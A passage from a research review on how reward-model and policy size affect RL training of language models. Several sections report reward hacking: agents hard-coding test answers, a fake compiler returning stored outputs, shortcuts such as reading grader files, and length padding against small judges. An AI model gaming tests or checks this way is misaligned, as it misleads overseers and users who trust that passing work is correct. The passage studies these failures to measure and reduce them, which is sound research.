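Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, applied a similar design to language models. They used GRPO to train models of several sizes on competitive programming problems, with the reward being the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. The suite had three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete suite, not used in training, served as the gold standard.

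The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete suite and less than 10% of the complete one. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. All the runs had the same reward and training budget, so this is direct evidence that a larger language model can exploit a flawed reward more.

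However, the hack rate does not count programs that fail both suites as hacks, so the 8% does not show that the smallest model was solving the problems honestly. It may have been failing at both the task and the exploit. The comparison of sizes does not include the share of problems each model solved, which would settle this.

How much hacking is found also depends on when it is measured. The 14-billion model's pass rate on the complete suite rose to 49% at around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete suite climbed to 86%. Hacking was consistently frequent only from about step 164. If training had stopped at step 100, the same model would have appeared mostly free of hacking. A smaller model that had not started to hack by the end might have done so with more steps.

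The rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters is also harder to interpret than the rise from 1.5 to 7 billion. Beigi and colleagues asked each model about the flaws directly and scored how well it understood them. In the size comparison, the 7-billion model scored 0.62 and the main 14-billion model, which was instruction-tuned, scored 0.78. In a separate comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the base version of the 7-billion model also scored 0.62, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. If the size comparison used the base version, much of the difference between the 7-billion and 14-billion models may come from instruction tuning.

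The researchers also list a 32-billion-parameter model in their setup, but the size comparison stops at 14 billion. A result at 32 billion would be informative because a larger model might solve enough of the problems to gain little from exploiting the flaws.

### What the claim assumes

The claim that a larger policy exploits a flawed reward more assumes that the policy is able to exploit the flaw, that a larger policy finds it sooner, and that exploiting it earns more reward than doing the task honestly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a general version of the argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward compresses many qualities into one score, so a sound proof and a fabricated one may score the same, and optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce. They hypothesize that the problem will get worse as models become more capable.

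A simplified policy with only two strategies shows how the assumptions depend on one another. Suppose that it uses the flaw with probability $q$ and earns an average reward of $e$ when it does. Otherwise it attempts the task honestly and earns $h$. Its expected reward is:

$$J = q\,e + (1-q)\,h$$

Let $q = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the reward model's loss and $z$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The slope of the expected reward is then:

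$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q\,(1-q)\,(e-h)$$

Training changes $z$ in proportion to this slope. If $q$ is zero, the policy never learns to use the flaw, however much reward it would earn. If $q$ is small, learning starts slowly. If $h$ is greater than $e$, training moves the policy away from the flaw. A larger policy may start with a higher $q$ and a higher $e$, but it probably has a higher $h$ too, so the formula alone does not determine which policy will exploit the flaw more.

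**The policy can exploit the flaw.** Some flaws take skill to exploit. Beigi and colleagues showed their models a fixed set of programs that exploited the incomplete test suite and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave clear answers to all three questions for only 10% of the programs, the 7-billion model for 62%, and the 14-billion model for 78%. This fits the idea that the smallest model hacked little because it mostly lacked the skill to exploit the flaws.

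A model that understands a flaw does not always exploit it. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored highest on these questions, at 82%, but its hack rate was 48%, lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

Which exploits a policy can reach also depends on the task environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 finished models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and recorded when they took illegitimate shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or taking answers from files meant for the grader. When he restricted file access and checked the intermediate steps, the same models' average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, because most of the shortcuts were no longer available. The models completed about as many tasks as before, 82.8% compared with 83.2%.

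Many flaws in learned judges take no special skill to exploit. Even a small language model can write the longer summaries and extra lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models scored higher, so a larger model has little advantage in exploiting flaws of that kind.

**A larger policy finds the flaw sooner.** Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has already tried. If each training step draws 512 responses, a policy that stumbles on an exploit once in 10,000 responses will do so about once every 20 steps, while one that stumbles on it once in a million will do so about once every 2,000 steps. A 200-step run will probably reinforce the exploit in the first policy and never encounter it in the second. If the chance of stumbling on the exploit rises gradually with policy size, the final hack rates could therefore still show what looks like a sharp threshold.

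Beigi and colleagues found that a model starts hacking much sooner when it is already familiar with a flaw. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had begun to hack on the complete suite, which reduced its hack rate to 3%. When they returned it to the flawed suite, it was hacking frequently again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that knew about such flaws from pretraining might also start early, and larger models may know more of them.

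But this compares one model with itself, and the size comparison gives only final hack rates, so it does not show whether the larger models began to hack earlier. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. This assumption has the least evidence of the three.

**Exploiting the flaw earns more reward than honest work.** The evidence here is stronger, though it comes mostly from finished models. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23, and the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be reliable on its own.

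The effect may be larger when honest work cannot succeed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to particular tests on 1 of 145 ordinary problems and on 4 of 9 problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 3 of the 145 and 3 of the 9. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large for both agents.

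*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the two rewards are known. An agent had to write a compiler, and a search procedure kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search instead selected a later version that stored the expected results of the visible tests and returned those without compiling anything. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

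In the notation above, $e$ was 0.97 and $h$ was 0.53. The search chose between finished programs, much as best-of-n chooses between responses, and involved no training. Training on the visible score alone would also have given the fake compiler the higher reward.

### When honest work gets easier too

The main objection to the claim is that a larger policy can also do the real task better, so it has less to gain from the flaw. Suppose a policy uses a flaw in 1% of its responses and earns 0.95 when it does. If its honest attempts earn 0.40, the slope is about 0.0054. If a larger policy earns 0.90 honestly and is otherwise the same, the slope is about 0.0005, so at first it learns the exploit eleven times more slowly. A policy that always earned full marks honestly would gain no reward from the exploit.

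*SpecBench* offers some support for this objection. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones, as ranked by MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps.

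Deliberate exploits were rare and did not cause most of the gap. In one database task, the features worked separately but could not share information, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate hacking. A stronger model may therefore have a smaller gap because it writes better software, even if it is just as likely to exploit a flaw it finds.

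Giving the agents visible tests for combinations of features had mixed effects. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked an incentive to. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers suggest that richer tests help only when a model can already pass them.

Gabor and colleagues also found a trend that favours the objection. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more of the problems had lower rates of reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked by far the most on problems with sound tests. But there was no significant trend over time across all developers, and on the problems with faulty tests GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini hacked more than Sonnet 3.7.

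The problems in *EvilGenie* stayed the same while the models improved. A better model should hack less on a fixed set of problems because it can solve more of them. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the hacking has moved to harder tasks, and models did hack more on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the gaps in the worst tenth of their runs grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Developers usually give more capable models longer and harder work, so a policy's hack rate does not necessarily fall as it improves.

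### Why finished models are weak evidence about size

Zhao and colleagues, Gabor and colleagues, and Thaman all compared finished models, which differ in training as well as size. For example, a developer may have trained a newer model specifically to avoid exploiting tests. General capability predicts hacking poorly in Thaman's benchmark, as the figures below show.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
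|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but one took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and the other took them in more than a tenth of its runs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had similar success rates but took shortcuts at very different rates.

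The two DeepSeek models are the most useful pair because they have the same architecture and pretraining, and each have 671 billion total parameters. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The shortcut rate was 0.6% for V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four kinds of task.

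The two models are the same size, so size cannot explain this difference. This suggests that the training after pretraining can matter a great deal. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in their whole post-training process, so it does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Among the other developers' models, rates are also higher in those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning.

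A fair test of size would train several models from one family on the same flawed reward, as Beigi and colleagues did, and would also record how well each model could do the task honestly. The finished models are better evidence of when exploitation becomes more likely than of the effect of size. Thaman, for example, compared each model with itself on easier and harder tasks, so differences in training between models could not have caused the increase in exploitation on the harder ones.

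### From tests to learned judges

A test suite has a maximum score, so a policy that passes every test honestly gains nothing more by exploiting a flaw in the suite. A reward model trained on comparisons usually has no maximum, so padding could raise the score of even an excellent note to the neighbour. A policy that writes better may start with a higher score and still gain from exploiting the reward model. The objection that larger policies need the flaw less is therefore weaker for reward models than for test suites.

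The case that larger policies exploit a flawed reward more is also weaker, at least for simple flaws such as a preference for length. This may be why policy size made so little difference in Gao and colleagues' results. Size should matter more when a flaw takes skill to exploit, for example when a judge accepts a false argument only if it is well constructed. That would fit a later creative-writing result, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked early under a reasoning judge.

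The range of policy sizes tested could also explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues' larger policy had five times as many parameters as the smaller one, while Pan and colleagues varied size by a factor of at least 100. In the coding experiment, the hack rate rose sixfold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but by only about a third between 7 and 14 billion. If exploitation rises mainly around a threshold size, two policies on the same side of it will exploit the reward to a similar degree.

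## Judge and policy size in mathematics and code

Problems in mathematics and code usually have answers that a program can check, so researchers can measure how much a policy improved without relying on a gold judge. They have compared the benefits of a larger judge and a larger policy in both selection and training experiments. Selection experiments use the judge to choose among the policy's answers, with best-of-n or a similar method, while training experiments use the judge's scores to update the policy. A larger judge helped in both, but its advantage was much smaller in training.

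### Choosing among solutions to school problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early selection experiment in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on written solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second GPT-3 model to predict those marks. The paper calls the first model the generator (the policy) and the second the verifier (the judge). At test time, the system used best-of-n with 100 solutions per problem.

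This method, with 6 billion parameters in each model, slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a set of problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems.

Cobbe and colleagues then varied the two sizes separately. A large policy with a small judge did significantly better than a small policy with a large judge. Selecting solutions with the judge remained very effective even when it was much smaller than the policy. The researchers suggested that the judge often used fairly coarse heuristics to separate good solutions from bad ones, rather than checking them thoroughly. A small network could probably learn such heuristics about as well as a large one, which would explain why the judge's size mattered less. The experiment did not identify the heuristics.

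The researchers also saw overoptimization. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, a KL distance of about 5 nats, and then began to fall. They thought a longer search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the judge rated highly.

These results come from weak policies. The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model solved only 20.6% of the problems with one attempt at each. By 2023, GPT-4 solved 97% of the test problems, according to *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). *TinyGSM* also repeated the comparison of sizes with much smaller models and got the opposite result.

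Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python programs, and fine-tuned policies of three sizes on them. They trained each judge on a policy's attempts at the original GSM8K training problems. In the main experiment, each policy wrote 48 solutions per test problem. The table shows the share of test problems each pair of policy and judge solved. The "No judge" column gives the policy's accuracy on a single attempt.

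| Policy parameters | No judge | 125M judge | 350M judge | 1.3B judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The smallest policy with the largest judge solved 76.1% of the problems, compared with 71.7% for the largest policy with the smallest judge. On average across the grid of model sizes, moving from the smallest to the largest judge added 9.1 percentage points, while moving from the smallest to the largest policy added 6.4. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since the 350-million-parameter judge did slightly worse than the smallest judge with the smallest policy. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the small policy with the large judge led by only 1.9 points.

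One way to reconcile the two studies is to split the accuracy of best-of-n into two factors:

$$A = C_n \times S$$

Here $C_n$ is the share of problems for which at least one of the $n$ solutions is correct, and $S$ is the share of those problems on which the judge picks a correct solution. An earlier version of Liu and colleagues' largest policy solved 94% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. If $C_n$ was also 94% in the grid, $S$ was about 76% for the smallest judge and about 87% for the largest. A better policy could then raise $C_n$ by at most 6 points, while the judge had more room to improve.

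The synthetic data had also made the policies nearly equal, with only 5.1 points between the smallest and largest on a single attempt. Cobbe and colleagues had only about 7,500 problems for training their policies, so policy size probably had more effect on how often a correct solution appeared. If so, the larger gain in each study came from enlarging the network that most limited performance. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differed in model family and in whether solutions were programs or prose.

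### Solver strength and problem difficulty

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied the limits on selection with newer models. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each solve problems and judge solutions from all the others. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. The researchers prompted the models to act as reasoning judges that accepted or rejected each solution, but did not train them as judges.

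A stronger policy's mistakes were much harder to detect. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared policies on problems that every policy had sometimes got wrong, so the stronger policy's mistakes did not simply come from different problems. Weak policies often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

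Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a measure that shows how much this matters. Suppose a policy's solutions are correct with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct solutions and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the system keeps sampling until the judge accepts a solution, the gain in accuracy is:

$$G = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p$$

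Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions (both figures are invented). If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong solutions, the share it accepts, $f$, is 0.32. About 87% of the accepted solutions are then correct, a gain of 17 points over the policy alone. If the judge rejects only 17% of the wrong solutions, $f$ is 0.83 and the gain is less than 2 points. The same judge can therefore be very useful for one policy and almost useless for another with the same accuracy.

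A good judge can make a small policy nearly as accurate as a larger policy with the same judge. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 10.3 points higher than the 9-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the lead fell to 2.5 points.

The benefit of a stronger judge depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at judging solutions. On the hardest problems, extra ability made little difference, and in mathematics the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution. On hard problems their own answers were often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. In the hard set, 39.1% of the rejections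 of correct solutions involved this mistake.

A judge that checks a solution by solving the problem again has to do most of the policy's work. The argument for a small judge assumes that choosing a solution is much easier than writing one, and this assumption is therefore not always true.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The two differed little on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and when the policy was strong, but in these cases neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on problems of intermediate difficulty when the solutions came from weaker policies.

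Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that judges helped most with solutions from other model families. Larger judges were more accurate overall, but they did not reliably accept wrong solutions less often, and in some families they accepted wrong solutions from their own family more often than smaller judges did. If trained reward models behave similarly, an experiment whose judge and policy come from the same family may understate the value of a larger judge.

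### Training a policy against a larger judge

Hou and colleagues tested the effects of judge size and policy size in training, using GLM models with 9 billion, 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. Their judges were reward models. For chat, these learned from human preferences between pairs of responses, and for mathematics and code, they learned to predict whether an answer was correct. The 9-billion and 32-billion judges learned from the same data with nearly the same training settings, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of judge size.

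To compare judges, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with either 4 or 16 sampled responses per prompt. The table gives its average score on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K and MMLU. The policy's average before reinforcement learning was 50.7.

| Judge | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
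| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With PPO and four responses per prompt, the policy gained 1.6 points from training against the 9-billion-parameter judge and 2.8 against the 32-billion one. Differences this small could partly be chance, but the larger judge did better in all four comparisons. It also did better with 4 responses per prompt than the smaller judge did with 16. Scoring takes roughly the same compute in those two cases, since the larger judge has about four times the parameters and scores a quarter as many responses, but the policy has to generate four times as much text with the smaller judge.

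Under PPO, the larger judge's average lead across the five benchmarks fell from 1.2 points with 4 responses to 0.6 with 16. MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, accounts for some of this drop. With 16 responses, training with the larger judge lowered the policy's MMLU score from 71.4 to 69.4, while training with the smaller judge lowered it to 71.1. On the other four benchmarks, the larger judge's lead fell from 1.6 points with 4 responses to 1.1 with 16.

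The smaller judge produced the better policy on AlignBench, a general chat test from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and Chinese-reasoning questions. They conjectured that the larger judge had overfitted noise in the preference data. People disagree about which of two chat responses is better, and a larger network can memorise more of their inconsistent choices. Marks for mathematics and code contain less of this noise, which would explain why the larger judge did better there.

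Hou and colleagues did not test the conjecture. It is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger judges were better, because Gao's gold judge labelled every pair consistently, so there was no such noise for the proxies to memorise. A direct test would train small and large judges on the same chat data with different amounts of label noise, and check whether the smaller judge does better only when there is more noise.

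### Why selection gains shrink in training

The larger judge's advantage was bigger in best-of-n than in PPO. Hou and colleagues found that, averaged over the four benchmarks other than MMLU, gains from PPO were well below those from best-of-n with the same judges. They suggested that errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training algorithm might explain this. Selecting answers and training a policy also differ in ways that would produce a gap even if the algorithm worked well.

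Best-of-n uses the judge at test time, whereas PPO uses it only during training. If a policy solves a problem in one of every four attempts, best-of-n with four attempts and a perfect judge solves it 68% of the time, without any learning. After PPO, the policy has to answer without the judge, and Hou and colleagues allowed it one response per test problem. It improves on a test problem only if what it learned from the training problems also applies there. A better judge can recognise a correct solution to a new problem even if the policy has not learned to write one.

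The judge's random errors also have different effects. Imagine that the policy writes one correct and one wrong solution, and that a small judge prefers the correct one 75% of the time and a large judge 85% of the time. In best-of-2, the accuracy on such pairs is 75% with the small judge and 85% with the large one. In training, a right choice pushes the policy toward correct solutions and a wrong choice pushes it the other way. If the judge is right with probability $a$, the average push is proportional to:

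$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

The relative strength of the training signal is 0.5 with the small judge and 0.7 with the large one, so the policy learns 40% faster with the large judge. But both judges push the policy in the same direction, and the small judge's random mistakes can average out over many steps. Sampling more responses per prompt has a similar effect, which may be why the large judge's lead was smaller with 16 responses than with 4.

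Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If both judges score a neatly written wrong proof above an untidy correct one, the policy only learns that preference more reliably from more responses. When Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly at first and then barely improved.

PPO also changes the responses that the judge has to score. Because of this concern, Hou and colleagues tested their judges on solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct as well as by a GLM model. Best-of-n results generally improved with the judge's size for both policies, so the larger judge's advantage is not limited to solutions from GLM models. This is only a partial check, because Llama had not been trained for thousands of steps against those judges.

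Training results for judges of a single size also show that testing a judge on selection alone is not enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that some judges did well in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. These judges either did not match the policy being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts. This complicates Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a judge from another family, since a judge that is good for selection may be less suitable for training. *SWE-RM* (2025) likewise concludes that, for software agents, selection performance is not a sufficient measure of a judge's quality.

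### Why larger policies gained less

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, larger policies gained less from training with a 32-billion-parameter judge. The average gain across MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one, and the benchmark scores indicate that these figures are percentage points. The researchers call the decline inverse scaling, but the term applies to the gain from training and does not mean that the larger policy ended with a lower score.

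A smaller gain is not evidence that the larger policy exploited the judge more. Suppose that, on tests with checkable answers, a small policy improves from 32% to 36% and a large one from 70% to 72%. The large policy gained half as much but still solves twice as many problems. It also had less room to improve, because it could already solve many of the problems that the small policy learned to solve in training. Neither result shows how much of the reward came from exploiting a flaw in the judge.

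The larger policy may have gained less because it had fewer errors left to correct. The 9-billion policy averaged 32.3% on the three benchmarks before training, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200-billion policy would have had to start at about 71%. If it started lower, then by this rough calculation, having fewer errors would explain only part of the smaller gain. But the remaining problems may also be harder to learn from. If a policy fails a problem in all of its sampled attempts, even a perfect judge has no correct solution to reward.

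Larger policies could also gain less because the judge is smaller than the policy. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a 32-billion-parameter judge would miss more of a 200-billion-parameter policy's mistakes and so give it less useful feedback. However, Hou and colleagues saw gains shrink with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter judge too, so a judge smaller than the policy cannot be the whole explanation. The larger policies may also have changed less during training. Gao and colleagues' larger policy covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, and Hou and colleagues used the same training strategy for every size.

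Testing whether exploitation contributed would require each policy's judge and benchmark scores, preferably for policies with similar room to improve. If the judge's scores rose as much for the large policy as for the small one, but the large policy's benchmark scores rose less, exploitation would be a plausible explanation. If both scores rose less for the large policy, it may have had less left to learn from that judge.

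## Pairings chosen for production models, and what each costs

Developers of production models have chosen very different sizes for the reward model relative to the policy. In 2022, OpenAI trained a policy with 175 billion parameters against a reward model about one twenty-ninth its size. More recent reports from Google and Nvidia describe reward models five to ten times larger than the policy. Developers rarely publish a comparison with the pairings they rejected, so most of these choices are weak evidence about which pairing works best, but we can count the computation each one requires.

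### Counting operations

As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Learning from a token takes about six per parameter, two to run the network forward and four to work backward to find how each parameter should change.

Suppose a policy with $N$ parameters writes a response of $T$ tokens. Writing it takes about $2NT$ operations. The reference model is the same size and reads the response once, for another $2NT$, and the update takes $6NT$. A reward model with $J$ parameters also reads the response once. Ignoring the prompt and any critic, the total is:

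$$C = 10NT + 2JT$$

If the policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, the total is 96 billion operations per token, of which the reward model accounts for 16 billion. Doubling the size of the reward model raises the total by 17%, to 112 billion, while doubling the size of the policy raises it by 83%, to 176 billion. The reward model would have to be five times the size of the policy for scoring to take as much compute as everything else combined.

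A reasoning judge uses more compute than an answer-only judge because it also generates its reasoning. If that reasoning is four times as long as the response, the judge processes a total of $5T$ tokens, which takes about $10JT$ FLOPs. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters would then use as much compute per response as an answer-only judge with 40 billion.

### OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter judge

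*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy. It attributes this choice to the large savings in compute and to the fact that training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made the larger reward models less suitable as the critic in PPO. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, so a larger reward model would also have meant a larger critic.

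Enlarging the critic adds more computation than enlarging the reward model. By the formula, training the 175-billion-parameter policy with the 6-billion-parameter reward model takes 1,762 billion operations per token, not counting the critic. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would raise this by 19%, to 2,100 billion. The critic has to be trained as well as run on each response, which takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. A 6-billion-parameter critic therefore adds 48 billion operations per token, while a 175-billion-parameter one adds 1,400 billion. Enlarging both models would have almost doubled the total, from 1,810 billion to 3,500 billion, with the critic accounting for four fifths of the increase. GRPO has no critic, so developers who use it don't have this reason to keep the reward model small.

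Even with the small reward model, InstructGPT improved on the original GPT-3. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. The reward model accounts for only part of this improvement, because InstructGPT had also learned from human-written answers before reinforcement learning began.

The reward models' accuracy also does not show how much a larger one could have helped. They predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach depends on how the labellers' disagreements were distributed. If 84% of labellers favoured the same response in every pair, two labellers chosen at random would agree about 73% of the time, but a reward model that always predicted the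 majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no reward model could do better than about 73%. A larger reward model therefore had between 0 and 11 points of static accuracy left to gain.

### Gemma 2's larger judge

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice for its Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy", but does not give its parameter count or explain the choice of size. The paper also does not specify whether each policy had its own reward model. A single reward model could not have been ten times the size of each policy, because the largest policy has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

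With a judge ten times the size of the policy, the formula gives $30NT$ operations per response, compared with $12NT$ when the two are the same size. Training takes two and a half times as much compute, and scoring accounts for two thirds of the larger total.

The Gemma 2 models did well for their size. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models' responses, the 27-billion-parameter model had a rating of 1218, compared with 1206 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The reward model's contribution to that result is unknown. It was also more oriented toward multi-turn conversations than the reward model for the previous Gemma release. The two smaller policies were pretrained to match a larger model's predictions, and all three were later trained on responses written mostly by a larger model. The researchers tested several design choices separately but do not report a test of the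 reward model's size.

### One policy and four judges at Nvidia

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. To compare them, they used each to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model called AceReason-Nemotron. For their production models, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters, they chose the 72-billion-parameter reward model, which is nine times the size of the smaller policy and about five times the size of the larger one.

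The main measure was ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which another language model compares responses. That model may favour long or heavily formatted answers, so the researchers also reported scores with style control, which is meant to separate the substance of a response from its style. The policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter judge scored highest with style control.

Training against the 7-billion-parameter judge left a large gap between the scores with and without style control. The policy raised its reward largely by writing longer responses, whereas response length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter judge. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the smallest judge prone to reward hacking. In their tests of the judges themselves, smaller reward models also gave more weight to style and less to overall quality.

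The researchers also tried several ways to keep training with the 7-billion-parameter judge from collapsing. The table shows the best checkpoint from each recipe, including the policy's score on AIME25, a competition mathematics exam.

| Recipe with the 7B judge | Training steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
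| KL penalty, equal weight for each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, equal weight, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Giving each response equal weight stopped long responses from dominating the update. Bounding the rewards between −1 and 1 limited the effect of extreme scores. Together, these changes allowed the run to continue almost three times as long. But between the second and third recipes, the ordinary ArenaHard score rose by 2.1 points while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8. The extra training may have improved style more than substance, though the differences are small and bounding the rewards could also have affected them.

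With the 72-billion-parameter judge, training was stable without these measures, and the policy scored slightly higher on ArenaHard without them (91.0 versus 90.0, or 89.4 versus 89.1 with style control). However, these runs used the 8-billion-parameter production policy, which was much stronger before training. The higher scores therefore do not show how much the larger judge helped, and the difference in stability may also have come partly from the policy.

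In the four-judge comparison, which kept the policy fixed, training with the 72-billion-parameter judge raised the AIME25 score about 3 points above the score with the 7-billion-parameter judge. That is about one more of the exam's 30 problems solved per attempt. The benefit was indirect, because the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. They attribute improvements of this kind to less repetitive and less verbose reasoning. The difference is not much larger than the effects of other choices in the recipe. The three recipes in the table differ by up to 2 points on AIME25, and leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF data lowered scores by about 2 points in an early experiment. On programming benchmarks, the choice of judge changed scores by less than 1%.

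Wang and colleagues also scored the judges on RewardBench, which measures static accuracy on pairs of responses. Accuracy rose with size, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion. The largest judge made about 40% fewer mistakes than the smallest. But a reward model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a newer model designed for reasoning, reached only 91.7% even in its better mode, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training had focused more on mathematics and code than on general human preferences.

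They found RewardBench more useful for rejecting bad judges than for choosing the best one, because judges with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the judge with the highest score did not always produce the best policy. They suggest that once most judges score above 90%, higher scores are a poor guide to the training result, and a judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long responses, matter more.

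### When a large judge is cheap

By the formula, scoring a 7-billion-parameter policy's whole response with a 72-billion-parameter judge would take 144 billion operations per token, about twice the 70 billion for everything else. Two features of Nvidia's recipe reduce the difference.

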